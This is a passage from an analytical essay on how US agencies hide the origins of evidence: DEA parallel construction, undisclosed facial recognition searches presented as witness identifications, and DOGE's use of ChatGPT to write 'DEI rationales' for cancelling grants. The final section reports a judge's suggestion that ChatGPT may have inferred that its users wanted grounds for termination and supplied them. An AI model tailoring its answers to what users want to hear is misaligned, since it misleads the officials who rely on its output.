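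DEA staff called Hemisphere a "pointer" and said its results were not necessarily precise. One analyst estimated it was about 80 per cent accurate in identifying relevant phone numbers, a figure the Inspector General could not confirm. Of the sources in this history, Hemisphere most resembles the benefits office's fraud model, because both suggest whom to investigate and have error rates that outsiders cannot check.

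Trainers told users to keep Hemisphere results out of official files and court documents. Instead, the investigator sent a second subpoena to the target's phone company and put that company's reply in the file. The second subpoena also had a practical purpose, because Hemisphere did not capture all of a target's calls. But a defence lawyer reading the file would see an ordinary subpoena for a phone number, with nothing to show how the investigator had picked it.

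Publicity changed Hemisphere's name and funding more than its operation. According to Wyden, the White House drug-policy office had funded it since 2009. The Obama administration suspended that money in 2013, the year the press exposed Hemisphere, but the programme continued on other federal funds as "Data Analytical Services". White House funding resumed in 2017, paused in 2021 and restarted in 2022, according to the copy of Wyden's letter in Whole Community News' *Wyden asks US to release documents about Hemisphere phone surveillance program*. The privacy group EPIC's *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details about the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023) puts the number of call records available to police at more than a trillion.

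On 11 March 2025, the Inspector General reissued the 2019 review with much of the Hemisphere chapter restored. The Cato Institute linked the release to its successful appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. The official notice attributes it to questions from congressional committees and the Inspector General's disagreement with some of the redactions. The Cato author knew of no public evidence that police had stopped using Hemisphere.

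The older call database came up in the criminal case *United States v. Hassanshahi*. A source told Homeland Security investigators about an Iranian who wanted help buying electrical equipment, and gave them the man's phone number. A search for that number in the DEA's database led to Hassanshahi, whom the government charged with breaking the trade embargo on Iran. According to emptywheel's blog post *DEA Likely Has More Than One Dragnet* (2015), the investigator gave "dramatically changing stories" about how he first identified Hassanshahi. The post infers parallel construction from these changes. The DEA eventually described the database in a declaration to the court. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence found on a laptop, because the database search was too remotely connected to the discovery of that evidence.

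The case also revealed that the government was using records collected for drug investigations to investigate other crimes. The Inspector General could not determine how often this happened, because the DEA had no automated count and said it would have to examine every record by hand.

### Secrecy agreements for cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one brand, imitates a phone mast so that nearby mobile phones connect to it and it can collect information about them. It can reportedly take data from hundreds of phones at once. The FBI had local police departments sign non-disclosure agreements about the devices. Human Rights Watch quotes an instruction to use "additional and independent investigative means and methods" to conceal the use of a simulator. The police might, for example, locate a suspect with the device and then build the case on other evidence.

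When the Special Operations Division provides a tip, the agency that holds the secret decides case by case what to pass on. The agreements instead committed local police in advance to hiding a tool they operated themselves. In 2015, USA Today reported that Baltimore police had used simulators, without disclosing it, to investigate crimes as minor as harassment and phone theft. When Human Rights Watch published its report, it was still debatable whether the Constitution allowed police to use the devices without a warrant. Judges have fewer chances to settle such a question if police hide the device.

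### Late notice of foreign-intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. The government must notify defendants when its evidence comes from this surveillance, but before the Justice Department changed its policy in 2013, the government failed to notify defendants whose prosecutions had involved it.

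Some of those defendants received notice of more conventional surveillance, under a court order naming an individual. The government later said that it "had not considered the particular question" of whether evidence obtained under such an order could itself derive from Section 702. One defendant's lawyers replied that this claim "strains credulity". Whatever the reason, disclosing the order made anyone less likely to ask what had led to it.

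Human Rights Watch shows that the omission had consequences for defendants. In a December 2012 speech in favour of renewing the law, Senator Dianne Feinstein implied that it had helped to investigate several people who had received no notice. One of them, Mohamed Osman Mohamud, was notified only after his conviction, while he awaited sentencing. Another defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, had already pleaded guilty. Judge John Gleeson let him withdraw the plea and called the government's earlier notice "misleading".

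The new policy did not settle when evidence counts as derived from the surveillance. In 2017, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional committee that the government decides this by applying the rules courts use for evidence tainted by an illegal search, including the independent-source exception. Officials can therefore decide privately that their later evidence is independent and that they owe the defendant no notice. They also say they have no duty to give notice of surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a separate intelligence authority.

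### Why the duty to disclose favourable evidence did not help

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence any evidence favourable to the accused. It later added that they have a "duty to learn" of such evidence from others acting for the government in the case, including the police. That duty should extend to what a DEA agent knows about a secret tip that began the case.

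But the duty falls on prosecutors, and agents sometimes withheld information from them. A federal prosecutor in Florida told Shiffman and Cooke that a DEA agent had told him an investigation began with an informant. When he pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip had come through the Special Operations Division from an NSA intercept. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. The Inspector General found training material stating that agents could not share the call database's reports with prosecutors, apparently because many prosecutors lacked the clearance to read classified material.

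When the defence did raise questions, prosecutors often argued that they did not have to ask the intelligence agencies. In a New York homicide and drug case in 2014, prosecutors wrote that the NSA "is not part of the prosecution team" and that they therefore did not have to disclose anything it held. Jessica Carmichael, a defence lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that an agency becomes part of the team once it supplies evidence, however far back in the chain.

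The defence also struggles to show that the origin of a case is "favourable" to it. A tip that led police to a car full of heroin looks like evidence of guilt. It might help the defendant by revealing an illegal search, entrapment or an unreliable source, but the defence can't show this without seeing it. In *United States v. Lara* (2013), a California drug case, the prosecutor refused to hand over DEA subpoenas because he saw nothing in them that could count as *Brady* material. Judge Elizabeth Laporte said, "I have to say that I wonder," but let him keep them.

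Defence lawyers who asked about secret surveillance without proof of it faced the same difficulty as the visa applicants in *Mehrara*. Syed Ali, a Texas shopkeeper accused of selling synthetic marijuana, had first come to the FBI's attention in a terrorism investigation, and his lawyer suspected secret surveillance. Prosecutors neither confirmed nor denied it, and called the lawyer's request an "impermissible speculative fishing expedition". In a case against alleged members of the hacking group Anonymous, Judge Liam O'Grady asked prosecutors why they couldn't simply check with the NSA, and told them, "You're acting like this is climbing Mount Everest." They agreed to make a first inquiry, but plea bargains resolved most of the case soon afterwards.

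Most drug defendants plead guilty before trial and never ask to see the evidence. Agents told Shiffman and Cooke that, for this reason, they seldom worried about exposure. If a case did go to trial, prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to protect the division. A persistent lawyer could therefore get a client released without the public learning about the hidden source, while another defendant whose case relied on the same source went to prison.

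*Arizona v. Wakil* shows what a defendant can lose by not knowing the real reason for a stop. Police used a whisper stop to hide a tracking device that the government had put on Wakil's rental car without a warrant. They gave an improper attachment to the windscreen as the reason for the stop. Proceedings in a federal court revealed that this was a pretext, and an Arizona judge overturned Wakil's conviction, rejecting the argument that the windscreen attachment gave the police an independent basis for the stop.

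### The agencies' defence

Officials say they must protect sources. An informant may be in danger if a suspect learns who talked, and traffickers can change phones once they know which ones the government is monitoring. The Supreme Court has accepted that the government may sometimes withhold an informant's identity, and the DEA's training documents cite one such decision, *Scher v. United States*.

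They also argue that the second body of evidence is lawful in its own right. Robert Litt, formerly the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that defendants generally have no right to challenge government activity that did not lead to the evidence against them. The prosecutor in *Lara* went further. The judge described an illegal search followed by a legal one that depended on it, and the prosecutor answered that the legal search would be an independent source and that he had no concern about it.

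The Inspector General accepted part of the defence, finding "nothing inherently inappropriate" in re-creating information from a confidential programme for use in court. He compared this to police confirming a confidential tip by ordinary methods. He objected only to using parallel construction to keep prosecutors from working out what they must disclose. The DEA denied doing this, and the investigators did not test the denial.

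Comparing parallel construction to acting on a tip is fair when the first source was lawful and the new evidence is conclusive. Twenty kilograms of cocaine are the same evidence whoever suggested the stop. But an investigator who subpoenas a number because Hemisphere produced it has not found that number independently. If Hemisphere was unlawful, a court would have to decide whether the later evidence was tainted, which it can't do if nobody tells it about Hemisphere.

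The agencies also had not carefully established that their original sources were lawful. The Inspector General found that the DEA had completed no comprehensive legal analysis before starting or joining any of the three programmes. When a field-office lawyer questioned the purchase-records subpoenas in 2008, a manager in the chief counsel's office replied that the project could continue unless a federal court ruled otherwise. A court was unlikely to do so, because the sellers had agreed in advance to cooperate and the buyers didn't know about the subpoenas. FBI agents who learned of the programme in 2013 objected that it collected everyone's purchases on the chance that a few were criminal, and one called it a fishing expedition.

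Courts also have ways to protect a source without deceiving the defendant. A judge can examine sensitive material privately, and a 1980 law, the Classified Information Procedures Act, lets courts approve redacted copies or summaries. If disclosure would still do too much damage, prosecutors can drop the charge. Under these procedures, a judge decides how much the defence needs to know, whereas in parallel construction the agency that wants to keep the secret decides.

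### Who held the records

Outsiders learned of the hidden sources by different routes, but the government or its contractors controlled the relevant records in every case.

| Hidden source | What brought it out | Records and who held them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Division tips | Internal documents and agents' accounts in Reuters, then Ciaramella's records request | The DEA had training notes but did not track tips after sending them | The Justice Department said it would review its policies and clarify its training |
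| DEA call database | *Hassanshahi*, press reports and the Inspector General | The DEA kept request forms with case numbers | Bulk collection stopped in 2013; phone companies now search their own records for the DEA |
| Purchase records | The Inspector General | The DEA kept the data and a spreadsheet of results | The DEA stopped issuing the subpoenas in 2013 |
| Hemisphere | Press reports in 2013, then the Inspector General | The phone company held the call records, the DEA its subpoenas | A new name, interrupted funding and a fuller public account in 2025 |
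| Cell-site simulators | Press reports, including USA Today's on Baltimore | The FBI and local police held the agreements | The law on warrants was still unsettled in January 2018 |
| Section 702 surveillance | A senator's speech and the department's later notices | The Justice Department and intelligence agencies | Some defendants received late notice; disputes continued over what counts as derived evidence |

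The public learned from leaks and press reports that a programme existed, but usually not which defendants it had affected. Litigation could connect a programme to a person, as in *Hassanshahi* and *Wakil*, but only one case at a time. The Inspector General could examine whole programmes but did not review individual prosecutions to see what defendants had been denied.

Auditors could have used the records for such a check. Each request to the call database's successor named the requester and the case, so they could have traced a report to the case file and interviewed the investigator. But in its own audits, the DEA mainly confirmed that the requester had chosen a reason from a drop-down list. It did not examine the free-text box, which was the only place on the form for the facts behind the request. The agency typically accepted a single sentence there.

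The Inspector General recommended that the Justice Department review its parallel construction policies for conflicts with its disclosure duties. He also recommended that, in the meantime, the department and the DEA make clear in their training that the technique does not replace those duties. The department accepted both recommendations in March 2019 and said work had begun. The 2025 edition reprints that response and restores redacted passages, but does not report what the policy review found.

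### How common the practice is

Insiders have described how often parallel construction is used, but without giving numbers. A senior DEA official told Shiffman and Cooke that it was a technique "we use every day", and Rizer said that using the division's tips in prosecutions was "a daily affair", but Litt was confident that it occurred in "a small minority" of criminal cases. These statements are compatible, because a technique can be used every day in a country this size and still affect few prosecutions.

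Human Rights Watch found dozens of published opinions that mention whisper stops or wall stops. They give a minimum count of admitted stops but don't show how common such stops are, because many opinions are unpublished, guilty pleas end most cases before a judge writes one, and opinions don't reveal stops whose origin was successfully concealed. The group's 95 cases don't show how common parallel construction is either, because it looked for cases where the practice seemed likely.

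A DEA official told Shiffman and Cooke that the agency did not track what happened to its tips once they reached the field, so it did not know how often its agents misled prosecutors.

The record also does not show how often the tips were wrong. One current or former agent said they were accurate 60 per cent of the time. If that is right, police acted on many tips that led to nothing, but court files mainly cover stops that ended in an arrest. If police stopped a driver for a lane change, asked questions while a dog circled the car, and then let the driver go, the driver would have had no reason to suspect a tip and no court case in which to ask about one.

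## Facial recognition searches reported as witness identifications

Police can use a witness identification to hide a facial recognition search, much as they use a traffic stop to hide a wiretap. A detective takes a still from a surveillance video and runs it through software that compares the face with mug shots, driver's licence photographs or pictures copied from the internet. The software returns a list of people who look similar. The detective chooses one and shows a witness that person's photograph in a photo lineup, among pictures of people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the police report may mention only the witness.

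In the law review article *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse (2025) calls this witness-washing and divides it into three steps. First, police use a complex technology at an important point in a case heading for court, such as software that searches a database for a face. Second, a person bases a decision on the output. Third, the prosecution presents the decision as that person's alone. These steps closely match the three conditions for origin laundering, with a court as the reviewer. The detective knows about the search but the witness may not, in which case cross-examining the witness won't reveal it.

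Rouse objects that in such lineups, as in the earlier robbery example, a witness may pick the suspect only because the software chose him for looking like the culprit. Witnesses can be wrong even without software, and in one study Rouse cites, about 37 per cent chose somebody known to be innocent.

A facial recognition search picks lookalikes out of millions of faces by design. Lookalikes also caused wrongful convictions before police had this software, but police had to come across them by chance. Richard Jones went to prison for a robbery in 2000 because a witness mistakenly identified him. Other prisoners kept telling him that he looked like a man named Ricky. After Jones had served nearly two decades, somebody showed the witness pictures of both men, and the witness could not tell them apart.

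Police in Pinellas County, Florida, began using facial recognition in 2001 and at one point reported 8,000 searches a month. New York City's police ran at least 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. Yet Rouse found only three appellate decisions in 24 years that dealt with its use in an investigation, and none of them assessed whether the technology was reliable. Nobody knows how many of the searches led to a prosecution, or how many prosecutions made no mention of the search.

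### *Lynch v. State*

In late 2015, two undercover officers in Florida bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. He had flagged down their car too suddenly for them to start their recording equipment, but one of them photographed him with a phone. They left without arresting him and later sent the photographs and the name to a crime analyst.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the Florida District Court of Appeals described the analyst's search, relying on her pretrial deposition. She first looked up people police had arrested at the address of the sale, without success. She then found several people nicknamed Midnight, but none looked like the man in the picture. After both searches failed, she tried a face-recognition program, which gave its results stars to show how likely a match was. Willie Lynch came first, with one star. The analyst did not know how many stars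 were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers his name, photograph and whole criminal record, and they promptly concluded that he was Midnight.

The officers' trial testimony was much shorter. According to Lynch's appeal brief, which Rouse quotes, one officer said he had obtained Lynch's name "through investigation" and then looked at pictures of him in a "known database". Both officers identified Lynch in court. Rouse points out that a detective could have given the same testimony a hundred years ago about a book of mug shots. The analyst did not testify. The jury convicted Lynch, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

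Lynch's only defence was that the officers had the wrong man, so he asked for the photographs of the other people the program had returned. The trial judge refused. On appeal, Lynch argued that withholding them violated *Brady*, the rule that prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence. To win, he had to show a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the result. The appeal judges held that he had not, partly because he couldn't show that any of the other people resembled him, which he would have needed the photographs to do.

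*You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* (Goldberg, 2021) criticises the decision and quotes an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer, who said that anyone who had used the review site Yelp would know that one star was not a high degree of confidence. The comparison may be unfair to the program, since the analyst who used it couldn't say what its star meant. But her inability to explain it is a reason to let the defence investigate.

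The appeal judges had other reasons, including that the jurors had compared the phone photograph with Lynch themselves. But a man whom software has selected for resembling a photograph will tend to look like it whether or not he is guilty. Lynch's lawyer had also decided not to call the analyst, because she would have said that Lynch was the man in the picture. So the defence helped to keep the search from the jury. It knew about the search only because Florida lets defendants question witnesses under oath before trial, which Rouse says is rare in American criminal cases.

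### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

It is still possible that the officers in *Lynch* identified the right man. In a Detroit case, the witness was wrong.

On 29 January 2023, a man reported being carjacked at gunpoint after spending part of the day with a woman he had just met. The next day, a woman handed in his stolen phone at a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. According to *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a police facial recognition search using images from the video returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff, and an analyst and a manager reviewed his choice and agreed.

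The victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup the following day. As a precaution, a detective other than the investigating officer chose the photographs, and the picture of Woodruff was not the one the search had returned. But using another picture doesn't remove the resemblance that made her a suspect, and this one was a mug shot from 2015. The victim said he was sure because he had spent several hours with the woman, though he had also told police that she might have drugged him and that he had passed out.

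The man police caught driving the stolen car said the woman was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad, and the victim gave the same name. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, still requested a warrant for Woodruff's arrest the day after the lineup. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver saw immediately that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. Oliver said she couldn't simply ignore a valid warrant, and she could not reach the prosecutors that day to have it withdrawn. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The case against her lasted until 7 March.

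Eight people took part in singling Woodruff out, including the investigator who chose her from the list and the magistrate who signed the warrant. Their agreement depended entirely on the same search, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. None of them had compared the video with Woodruff as she looked that month.

Woodruff sued Oliver, and in August 2025 the judge ruled for the officer. Her lawyer said she would appeal, according to The 'Gander's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Detroit police have since stopped arresting people based on lineups that came from a face search. The city also agreed to an audit in the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), which settled a case over another wrongful arrest. The auditors were to find every arrest or warrant up to August 2023 that followed a face-recognition lead and check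 whether police had used a lineup. They could find these cases because a police unit had logged each search request since February 2017, but could not have identified them from arrest reports that mentioned only a witness.

### What police wrote in their reports

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) covers many more cases. Its reporters spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments and obtained documents from 15 states on the use of face recognition in more than 1,000 investigations over four years. They then searched court records for mentions of the technology and contacted the defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached said they had not known it had been used.

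Some police reports described the search so vaguely that readers could not tell it had used facial recognition. Officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or, in Pflugerville, Texas, "by utilization of investigative databases". Other reports gave a different basis for the identification. Police in Evansville, Indiana, said they had recognised a man from his tattooed arms, his long hair and earlier booking photographs. Internal records showed that they had also used facial recognition, though the tattoos and hair may well have helped to confirm who he was.

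A detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, wrote in a sworn affidavit that a "credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid. The source was facial recognition software. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail in 2022, accused of buying luxury purses with stolen credit cards, and learned about the software from his lawyer. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the thief did not. A judge reading "credible source" would probably imagine a person and might ask how that person knew Reid. With software, it is more useful to ask how good the image was and who else the search returned.

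As a matter of policy, the police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to each facial recognition search result: "Please do not document this investigative lead." A deputy chief said that Florida's public-disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques, and that the department would reveal the source of a lead if asked in a criminal case. But a defendant whose file doesn't mention a search has little reason to ask about one.

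Miami's police, who kept detailed data on their searches, ran about 2,500 in four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. The Post estimated that only 1 in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the technology. The chief prosecutor said that in the vast majority of cases her office hadn't known either. After seeing the findings, the police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutor's office would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.

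These figures do not give a national rate. The Post approached only departments that had publicly acknowledged using face recognition, and only 30 supplied the incident reports and warrants it needed. Those departments may be more open than the rest, so the investigation may understate the secrecy, but nobody can check this without records from the others. The reporters could not reach every defendant, so some may have learned of a search without any public record of it.

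The records also do not prove that the software made a difference in every case. Miami police said they sometimes used it to find the social media accounts of people they had already identified, and in some cases marked "Positive ID" the victim had known the suspect. Omitting such a search conceals a police method, but it is origin laundering only if the search affected the conclusion.

The Post also knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in which a false match had played a part. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case, puts the number at 14 or more. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reports over a dozen, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least eight. All these counts are minimums, because they include a case only if somebody discovers that police used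 the software. They also don't give an error rate, since nobody has a reliable total of the arrests that followed a search.

### How a lead drops out of the file

Most of the departments in these cases would say that they don't arrest people because of a face match. Under the usual rule, a match is only an investigative lead, so officers need other evidence before they can arrest anyone.

The rule has a sound technical basis. Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief to the New Jersey Supreme Court, explained that facial recognition systems measure similarity and do not find a match in the ordinary sense. Police may set a low threshold so that a search always returns a full list of candidates. The top candidate may therefore not be the culprit, especially if the culprit isn't in the database.

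Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio says that the department's policy treated matches only as leads. In a letter about police policy, the ACLU of Maryland wrote that officers had received a warning that matches are only leads in most of the known wrongful arrests.

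Under the lead-only rule, a match is not evidence, so officers must look for more, and what they find becomes the stated ground for the arrest. An officer can then easily conclude that the match doesn't belong in the report. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville told The Washington Post that its detectives use many tools and databases and that it was "not protocol to list each of those". At trial, prosecutors can say that they do not intend to use the match. Some disclosure duties apply only to material that they do intend to use, and judges normally examine a method's scientific validity only when somebody offers its results as evidence. The rule is meant to stop police from relying too heavily on the software, but it can also keep anyone from testing it.

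Rouse compares police use of face recognition to their use of psychics. In 2001, a police DNA analyst in Florida drove a mattress pad from a murder investigation to Orlando for a psychic to inspect. Courts have little reason to examine a psychic's methods if the police then find real evidence. If a psychic names a man at random and a witness then picks him out, the witness provides new information, because the psychic didn't choose him for his resemblance to the murderer. Face recognition does select people by resemblance, which can make a later identification less informative, so Rouse thinks courts cannot treat it as just another source of tips.

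The software's suppliers may also restrict what police can present in court. In *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, detectives watched street-camera footage of a man shooting another man in February 2024. Six days later, they saw a man on a live feed with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk, and obtained video of him from a shop. They sent stills to the Fusion Center, a regional intelligence office, which used Clearview AI's face-recognition software and returned the name Qeyeon Tolbert.

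The report's disclaimer, which appears in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025), told investigators to treat the results as leads, verify them independently, and not share the information outside their agency. It also said that the results were "not intended or permitted to be used" as evidence in court or in any court filing. A detective then asked a judge for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. His affidavit said that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the man in the video. It did not mention face recognition or the disclaimer.

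The detective relied on the result in a court filing, which the disclaimer prohibited, and left out the warning that would have shown the judge how much weight to give it. If he had followed the disclaimer strictly, the judge still would not have known how he got Tolbert's name. A better rule would let police use a match only as a lead but require them to disclose that they had used it.

Officers searched the flat and found a gun and clothes that prosecutors regarded as important evidence. In January 2025, the trial judge excluded all of it. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said that a warning about its unreliability would have concerned the judge who issued the warrant. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that they had no reasonable chance of a conviction without the evidence, as The Record reported.

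The State says that the affidavit contained nothing false and gave enough grounds for a search even without Tolbert's name, because police had watched a man who resembled the killer go in and out of the building. The detective also testified that the police had compared the shop video with other pictures of Tolbert. Tolbert's lawyers reply that the Fusion Center had supplied only a "likely match", which the detective turned into an identification. They add that the footage from the night of the murder shows the killer entering another building but doesn't show him entering Tolbert's. The ACLU notes that the facial recognition search returned several people.

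The appeal court reversed the exclusion in September 2025 without approving the search. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings. He had to decide whether the detective had made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and, if so, whether the rest of the affidavit justified a warrant. He also had to decide whether the detective had hidden an important inference. Under Ohio law, that depends on how directly the inference bears on the grounds for the search and whether the reasoning behind it is so complex that the issuing judge needs to test it. The face match seems to meet both criteria, since it supplied the suspect's name through a process few judges could reconstruct from the word "identification".

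The court excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed a second time. That appeal was still undecided in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

### What the defence may see

In *Tolbert*, the prosecutor eventually told the defence about the search. Other courts have had to decide whether defendants have a right to such information and, if so, how much.

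A Maryland appeal court gave the most direct refusal in *Geiger v. State* (2017). Police had run the photograph from a fake North Carolina driver's licence through face-recognition software, which led them to the defendant's real Maryland licence. At trial, the prosecution relied on a comparison of the two photographs. The court held that the software's reliability "does not matter", because the software had only given the investigator a lead and the Maryland licence "spoke for itself". In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York trial judge reasoned similarly that the defence needed no further information about the software, because it had only prompted the investigation and would not feature at trial.

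The practical argument for this position is that police follow up many tips, and a trial would take far longer if prosecutors had to defend the reliability of each one. The argument is strongest when a tip leads to conclusive evidence, such as a fingerprint or stolen goods in the suspect's home. It is weaker in *Geiger*, because the software had searched for a face like the one on the fake licence. Anyone comparing the two photographs in court was in much the same position as a witness at a lineup.

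In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, who was charged with armed robbery, information about a facial recognition search. He had asked for 13 items, including the original and edited versions of the photograph, the full list of candidates, the software's error rates, the analyst's qualifications and the source code. An expert had explained why the defence needed them. But the court also held that the reason police put someone in a lineup is irrelevant to whether the lineup was unduly suggestive, so Arteaga couldn't use the software's role in selecting him to show that the lineup procedure was unfair.

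The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the question in *State v. Tybear Miles*, decided unanimously on 24 June 2026. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant watched footage from nearby streets, recognised a man he knew as Fat Daddy, and gave police the man's Instagram name. The police ran the profile picture through a face-recognition system, which returned Tybear Miles among others. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later identified him in pictures from a shop, taken about an hour and a half before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

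The prosecutors said the informant's information alone would have led them to Miles, and that they would not mention the search at trial. Their argument for independent corroboration is stronger than in most of the cases above. The informant had picked out Fat Daddy before anybody used the software, and a sister is much less likely than a stranger to mistake a lookalike for her brother. The state's police chiefs argued similarly in their brief, NJSACOP (2025), that the technology had played only a minimal role.

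Miles disputed that the police would have found him or spoken to those witnesses without the search. He also wanted to argue that somebody else on the list was the culprit. The prosecution had handed over the results of what appeared to be two searches. In one, he ranked eighth out of ten. In the other, pictures of him took the first five places, followed by pictures of five other people.

The court held that Miles needed information about the search to contest whether police would have found him anyway, a question it did not decide. It ordered the State to identify the tools it had used and explain how it had used them. The defence could use this information to question the witnesses' identifications, challenge the investigation or suggest another culprit. The judges said that a fair trial would require at least this basic information in most cases. The state's Attorney General opposed wider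 disclosure but agreed that it was prudent to reveal which image police had searched and which matches came back.

But the court rejected the idea that *Arteaga* had created a checklist of 13 items for every case. Defendants who want source code or other trade secrets must show a particular need for them, and Miles's lawyer said he didn't know whether the code would help. This limit seems sensible, because to judge whether a lineup was independent, a defence lawyer mainly needs to know that police ran a search, what picture they used and who else came up.

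Miles did better than Lynch partly because he requested the material under a different rule. New Jersey gives defendants broad access to the prosecution's file before trial, and Miles had to show only that the material was relevant. Lynch was appealing his conviction and had to show that the material would probably have changed the result. A defendant in a state without New Jersey's rule could still, like Lynch, have to prove what is in photographs he has never seen.

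A disclosure order works only if somebody has the records and will hand them over. In *Miles*, the New Jersey State Police found no record of a search request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from. In *Arteaga*, The Washington Post reported that New York City's police had run the search for their New Jersey colleagues and declined to provide the information. Prosecutors reduced the charges as a result. By then, Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery, while maintaining his innocence, so that he could go home to his two children.

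## Two government decisions whose AI origin was exposed by inquiry

In two government decisions of 2025, a chatbot supplied reasons for what officials already favoured, whereas in most of the police cases software suggested a suspect and a witness supplied the public reason. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the US president's executive office, used ChatGPT while cancelling more than 1,400 humanities grants. In England, West Midlands Police relied partly on Microsoft Copilot when they argued for excluding an Israeli club's fans from a football match in Birmingham. Outsiders learned about the chatbots only months later, through a lawsuit in New York and official inquiries in Britain.

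### How DOGE chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Outside experts review the applications, a council of private citizens makes recommendations, and the agency's chairperson decides. NEH rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, an official there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

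In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what followed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each grant low, medium, high or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and a few related subjects.

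On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience in government or in running grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was still unpaid, and Cavanaugh suggested the government could presumably claw it back. McDonald later testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

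Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate, so he used ChatGPT to check those that NEH staff had rated N/A. He pasted in each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", give a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

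ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, on the ground that it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also answered yes for a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and a museum of ornamental metalwork. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss books about war, but yes for a series of talks about Chinese American veterans. McMahon concluded that the two veterans' projects differed only in ethnicity.

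She also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted grounds for termination and supplied them. But the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers. Fox asked whether the projects related "at all" to an undefined idea, and most humanities projects have some connection with culture, history or identity. He did not ask how strong the connection was or what counted against it. ChatGPT could still decline to apply the label, as it did when it answered "no" for the West Texas project.

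### The rationale column and the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the ratings from NEH's own staff to make the lists he sent to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the rationales. He testified that he did not know, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to terminate.

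McDonald tested the reasons he was given. On 1 April, he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. At his deposition, a lawyer showed him the rationale for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald agreed that this mischaracterised the grant. In April, he could object only to the rationales that looked wrong. If he had known then that a chatbot had produced them from short descriptions, he would have had grounds to question them all.

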